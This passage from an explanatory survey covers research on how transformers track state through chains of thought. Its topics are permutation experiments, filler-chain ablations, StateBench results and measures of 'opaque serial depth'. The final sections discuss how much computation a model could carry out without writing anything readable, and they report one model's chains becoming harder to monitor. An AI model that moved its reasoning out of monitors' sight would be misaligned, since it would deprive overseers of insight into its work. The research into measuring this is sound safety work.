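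To test whether the network used a shortcut based on the list alone, Zhang and colleagues divided each group into subsets. In A5, for example, they separated permutations that rotate three objects from those that rotate five. Each training list contained elements from only one subset, while the test lists mixed them. The transformer with a chain still made no errors, but the LSTM failed. A shortcut tied to particular kinds of list is therefore unlikely, though Zhang and colleagues point out that other shortcuts remain possible.

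They then used activation patching on a 12-layer network in the style of GPT-2. The input consisted of the list, a separator and the states written so far. They ran the network on a second input with a different next state, and copied the output of one attention head or feed-forward step from that run into the original one. Let q be the correct next state for the original input and q′ the one for the second input. If P and P* are the probabilities before and after patching, the score is

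½ · [(P*(q′) − P(q′))/P(q′) + (P(q) − P*(q))/P*(q)].

Suppose the patch raises the probability of q′ from 0.02 to 0.5 and lowers that of q from 0.9 to 0.3. The score is then ½·(24 + 2) = 13. It is this high mostly because q′ started with a small probability, so the score is better for finding important components than for comparing their importance.

At every step, the largest effects came from the first layer's feed-forward block at the position of the next shuffle and from late layers' feed-forward blocks at the last written state. Individual attention heads had little effect, although some consistently carried information from the next shuffle to the last state. On longer lists, other heads also gathered information about the list at the separator, where later positions could read it.

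The last feed-forward step accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Its hidden units work like entries in a multiplication table. A5 has 3,600 combinations of a previous state and a next shuffle, and exactly 60 of them lead to any given new state, one from each previous state. Many hidden units were active mainly on the 60 combinations for one state, and they raised that state's score.

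Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0% of the last layer's units to a state in this way, compared with 79.6% one layer earlier and 38.7% two layers earlier. About 15.5% of the last layer's units matched their 60 combinations perfectly.

They also compared which units were active on different inputs, measuring overlap as |N ∩ N′|/|N ∪ N′|, where N and N′ are the sets of active units on two inputs. The overlap was close to 1 when the inputs led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different ones. This is good evidence that the network represents a state the same way regardless of which inputs led to it. But the patching replaced whole feed-forward steps, so it doesn't establish what each unit contributes.

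This network runs the sequential algorithm over tokens rather than layers. To explain the mechanism of such a model, one has to specify which steps happen within a forward pass and which go through the chain of thought.

### Skipped steps and false states

Ordinary explanations often skip steps, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on chains with some states randomly left out. At the last written state, linear probes could recover the next three states, each becoming readable in a later layer than the one before. The network had learned to perform up to three updates before writing anything more.

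To find out which written states mattered, the researchers put false ones into the chain. An error anywhere except in the last state hardly affected the next prediction. When the last state was false, accuracy fell to 0.017. This would be expected if the network updates the last written state, because applying the same shuffle to the false arrangement and the true one always gives different results.

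Training on chains with false last states raised this accuracy to 0.896. Probes could then read the true previous state in the layers before the last feed-forward step, even though the chain gave a false one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network retrieves the true state from the vectors of the previous step, but it might instead recompute it from an earlier correct state. In either case, the written token no longer determines what the network does next.

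The chain didn't solve the problem of generalising to longer lists. After training on lists of up to 20 elements, the network wrote entirely correct chains at these rates:

| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a chain | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each step still needs only one table lookup, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the fall. The experimenters removed the network's explicit position embeddings because doing so tends to help with longer inputs.

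### Taking the chain away

If the serial work happens in the chain, removing the chain's content should remove its benefit. *Ceiling of a Task* proves a version of this. Suppose someone replaces the model's chain with text that depends only on the question. A shallow circuit could have produced that text, and the model reads it in one pass. The combined procedure has constant depth, so its accuracy can't exceed the task's ceiling, however long the original chain was.

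A related theorem covers shallow circuits that imitate the model's chains. Let η be the average distance between the distribution of chains the model writes and the distribution a shallow circuit produces, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no chain in common. Replacing the model's chains with the circuit's changes the model's accuracy by at most η. On A5, the accuracy ceiling approaches 1/60 as the lists grow, so for a model that is always right, the lower bound on η approaches 59/60 for any shallow circuit.

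In the experiments, four-layer transformers that wrote out each running product had an accuracy of 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 1/60 expected from random guessing. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, networks had an accuracy between 0.709 and 0.804 on lists of 32 elements with their chain, and at most 0.019 without its content.

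These results show that the networks' answers depend on their chains, but they are weak evidence that the task requires a chain. Accuracy also fell to chance on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. On A5, it fell to chance even for lists of eight elements, although four-layer networks trained without a chain can track about 30. The networks had apparently learned only to read the answer from the chain.

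He and colleagues also trained networks to write only every k-th product, but only networks that wrote all n products did better than chance. The bound doesn't explain this, because for any fixed k a constant-depth circuit can compose k elements at a time, so training must have failed to find that solution.

Larger models show a similar pattern. The researchers described A5 in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt named 60 orientations of an object and listed the effect of every rotation it used, and the model had to give the final orientation. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. For more than eight rotations, no model was right more than 7.5% of the time.

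If errors at each step were independent, the first two results would imply that Qwen3-32B gets each rotation right about 89% and 86% of the time, respectively. At 86%, it would still get about 16% of lists of 12 right. It did worse, so its errors apparently became more frequent as the lists grew. A chain provides enough depth for this task, but the model still has to look up every product correctly.

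With filler or no chain of thought, all Qwen3 models scored at most 0.030 at every length, including on Z60 and A4 × Z5. Composing four rotations takes only two rounds of pairwise composition, and these models have dozens of layers, so the bound can't explain the failure at this length either. The models may never have learned to use such a table without writing down the intermediate results.

### What the chain does in mathematics problems

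The same researchers tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They replaced the models' chains of thought with filler on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On MATH-500, filler reduced accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME problems and by 69 points on the 2025 problems.

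Nobody knows the ceiling of these benchmarks. *Ceiling of a Task* describes the remaining accuracy as the part that a model solves without serial computation. That accuracy is a property of the model tested rather than of the problems, because a model can depend completely on its chain for a task, such as Z60, that another network solves in one pass.

Cutting the chain short gives a better idea of when the answer becomes available. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 competition, the researchers kept only the first part of each chain and made the model answer:

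| Part of the chain kept | Kept part already states the answer | Model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

The kept text stated the answer slightly more often than the model answered correctly, so the model seems to have done little further work in the final pass. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, which fits this explanation because shuffling keeps the sentence that states the answer. This result doesn't show that the order was unimportant while the model was writing the chain.

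Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as deleting the chain, although the answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He and colleagues argue that recovering it would require serial work. But shuffling also loses information, because the same tokens can form many different texts, and more depth would not restore that information.

### Pretrained models on StateBench

StateBench, which sorts variable assignments into four levels, also tests models not specially trained on it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports results for two seven-billion-parameter models, the transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid version with Gated DeltaNet layers. Each problem appears in six forms, such as computer code, spreadsheet cells, people moving between rooms and numbers hidden in unrelated text. The reported result is the best of the six.

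Both models did well when every assignment repeated the variable's initial value. When later assignments could overwrite earlier ones, they were right only about 90% of the time and got worse on long inputs. With swaps, they did no better than chance at any length.

The circuit bound doesn't explain the results on swaps, because the hybrid's recurrent layers can in principle track every finite-state system and the shortest problems have only about ten assignments. Small models were nearly perfect on some problems worded as hidden numbers, but close to chance on the same problems worded as spreadsheet cells. A failure in one format is therefore poor evidence about which states a model can track.

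The benchmark was also run on four frontier models from autumn 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to produce the final values instead of choosing among five answers. All four did well on constant and overwritten variables, but on solvable updates and swaps their accuracy fell to chance as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, or very roughly several hundred to a few thousand assignments.

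These models thus failed on both sides of the presumed boundary between TC0 and NC1. Their performance dropped between overwriting and modular counting, where sensitivity to individual updates rises sharply. Outside synthetic tests, many Python functions in the CruxEval benchmark also had very high sensitivity, while many others had very low sensitivity.

In theory, a model that writes a long enough chain of thought can handle all four levels. To attribute one of these failures to limited depth, an experimenter would have to record how many intermediate states the model wrote and whether its first error came from a skipped update or a false lookup.

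### States that climb through the layers

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue that a transformer's layout makes it difficult to track state. Let s(t) be the state after input x(t), with s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)). If the network computes s(t−1) in one layer, it can use that result to compute s(t) only in a higher layer. Each update therefore moves the state to a higher layer, until no layers are left.

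In one of their examples, Gemini 3 in its fast mode was told to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply to guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, but no number fits all three replies. To answer consistently, it would have had to keep track of the range its earlier replies allowed.

A state can also be inaccessible to later computation long before the model runs out of layers. In another example, Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, a 2025 model treated this as a river bank, but it then answered that there was very likely a cash machine there. Mozer and colleagues cite experiments on Gemma 2 9B in which the river meaning became clear only in deeper layers. The lower layers don't have access to that result at later tokens, so they may start from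 the wrong meaning. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models make this mistake much less often.

How fast a state moves up through the layers depends on the algorithm. It rises far more slowly if the model combines updates in a tree than if it applies one update per layer, and a variable that the input simply overwrites needn't rise at all. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic depth is enough for regular languages and that training can find such shortcuts. A state's appearance in ever higher layers is therefore not enough to show that the model updates it sequentially.

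Writing a token makes the state available to the lowest layers again. Mozer and colleagues consider this an inefficient way to make inferences that people make automatically, such as working out which meaning of "bank" is intended. They prefer recurrent architectures, which return the state to lower layers without writing it down. Repeating a fixed block of layers doesn't achieve this for inputs of unlimited length, because the state still moves through a finite number of layers.

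### Measuring how much a model can leave unwritten

Recurrence would also let models carry out long calculations that nobody can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how long these calculations can be in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They mark the points in a computation that people can interpret, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between such points in the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function.

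Their gates either combine two numbers, for example by addition or multiplication, or apply a function to one number. Adding T numbers therefore takes a tree of about log₂ T levels, whereas a TC0 circuit can do it in constant depth. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and replaces negative numbers by zero, which takes two levels.
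- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and replaces negative numbers by zero, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 levels.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 levels.

The depth is at most nine. For the language model Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate at most 4,370 + 8·log₂ T levels on T tokens, or 4,490 at its maximum of 32,768 tokens. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the limit is 11,662. These are upper bounds, so a shallower circuit may exist. A level is also not a step of reasoning, since adding up the entries of a single vector already takes several levels. Counting layers is usually more informative than counting levels for rejecting a proposed permutation algorithm.

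Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, make the measure more specific. They allow any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limit circuits to 10^26 gates to exclude giant lookup tables. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and S tokens, the depth is roughly

L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and at most 1,024 tokens, so this gives 12·(40 + 10 + 17) = 804. An ordinary chain of any number of tokens leaves it at 804. If the model instead fed back a hidden vector 100 times without writing anything, its depth would be about 80,400.

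| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes ordinary tokens | one pass |
| Network with recurrent layers | grows in proportion to the number of tokens |
| Hidden vectors fed back in place of tokens | one pass times the number of steps |
| Block of layers repeated in each pass | one repetition times the number of repetitions |
| Hidden vectors stored between queries | no limit set by the model's size and input length |

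Which tokens count as readable is partly a matter of judgement. Sheffield and colleagues require that the model first learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand, that virtually all the available tokens come from that training, and that no later change makes the model treat them as another kind of data. A chain that becomes garbled during reinforcement learning still counts as readable, because the researchers want developers to be able to calculate the measure before training begins. A low value therefore limits how much serial computation can bypass the chain, but doesn't ensure that people can understand the chain.

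Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and they found that depth has grown little in recent years. Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer than standard transformers because it uses Gated DeltaNet layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, which they attribute to a flaw in their definition of depth that gives too much weight to long but very small calculations.

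Outsiders have only indirect information about closed models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are substantially harder to monitor than those of its earlier models. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist said that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. They point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4, but they consider it unclear why its chains became harder to monitor.
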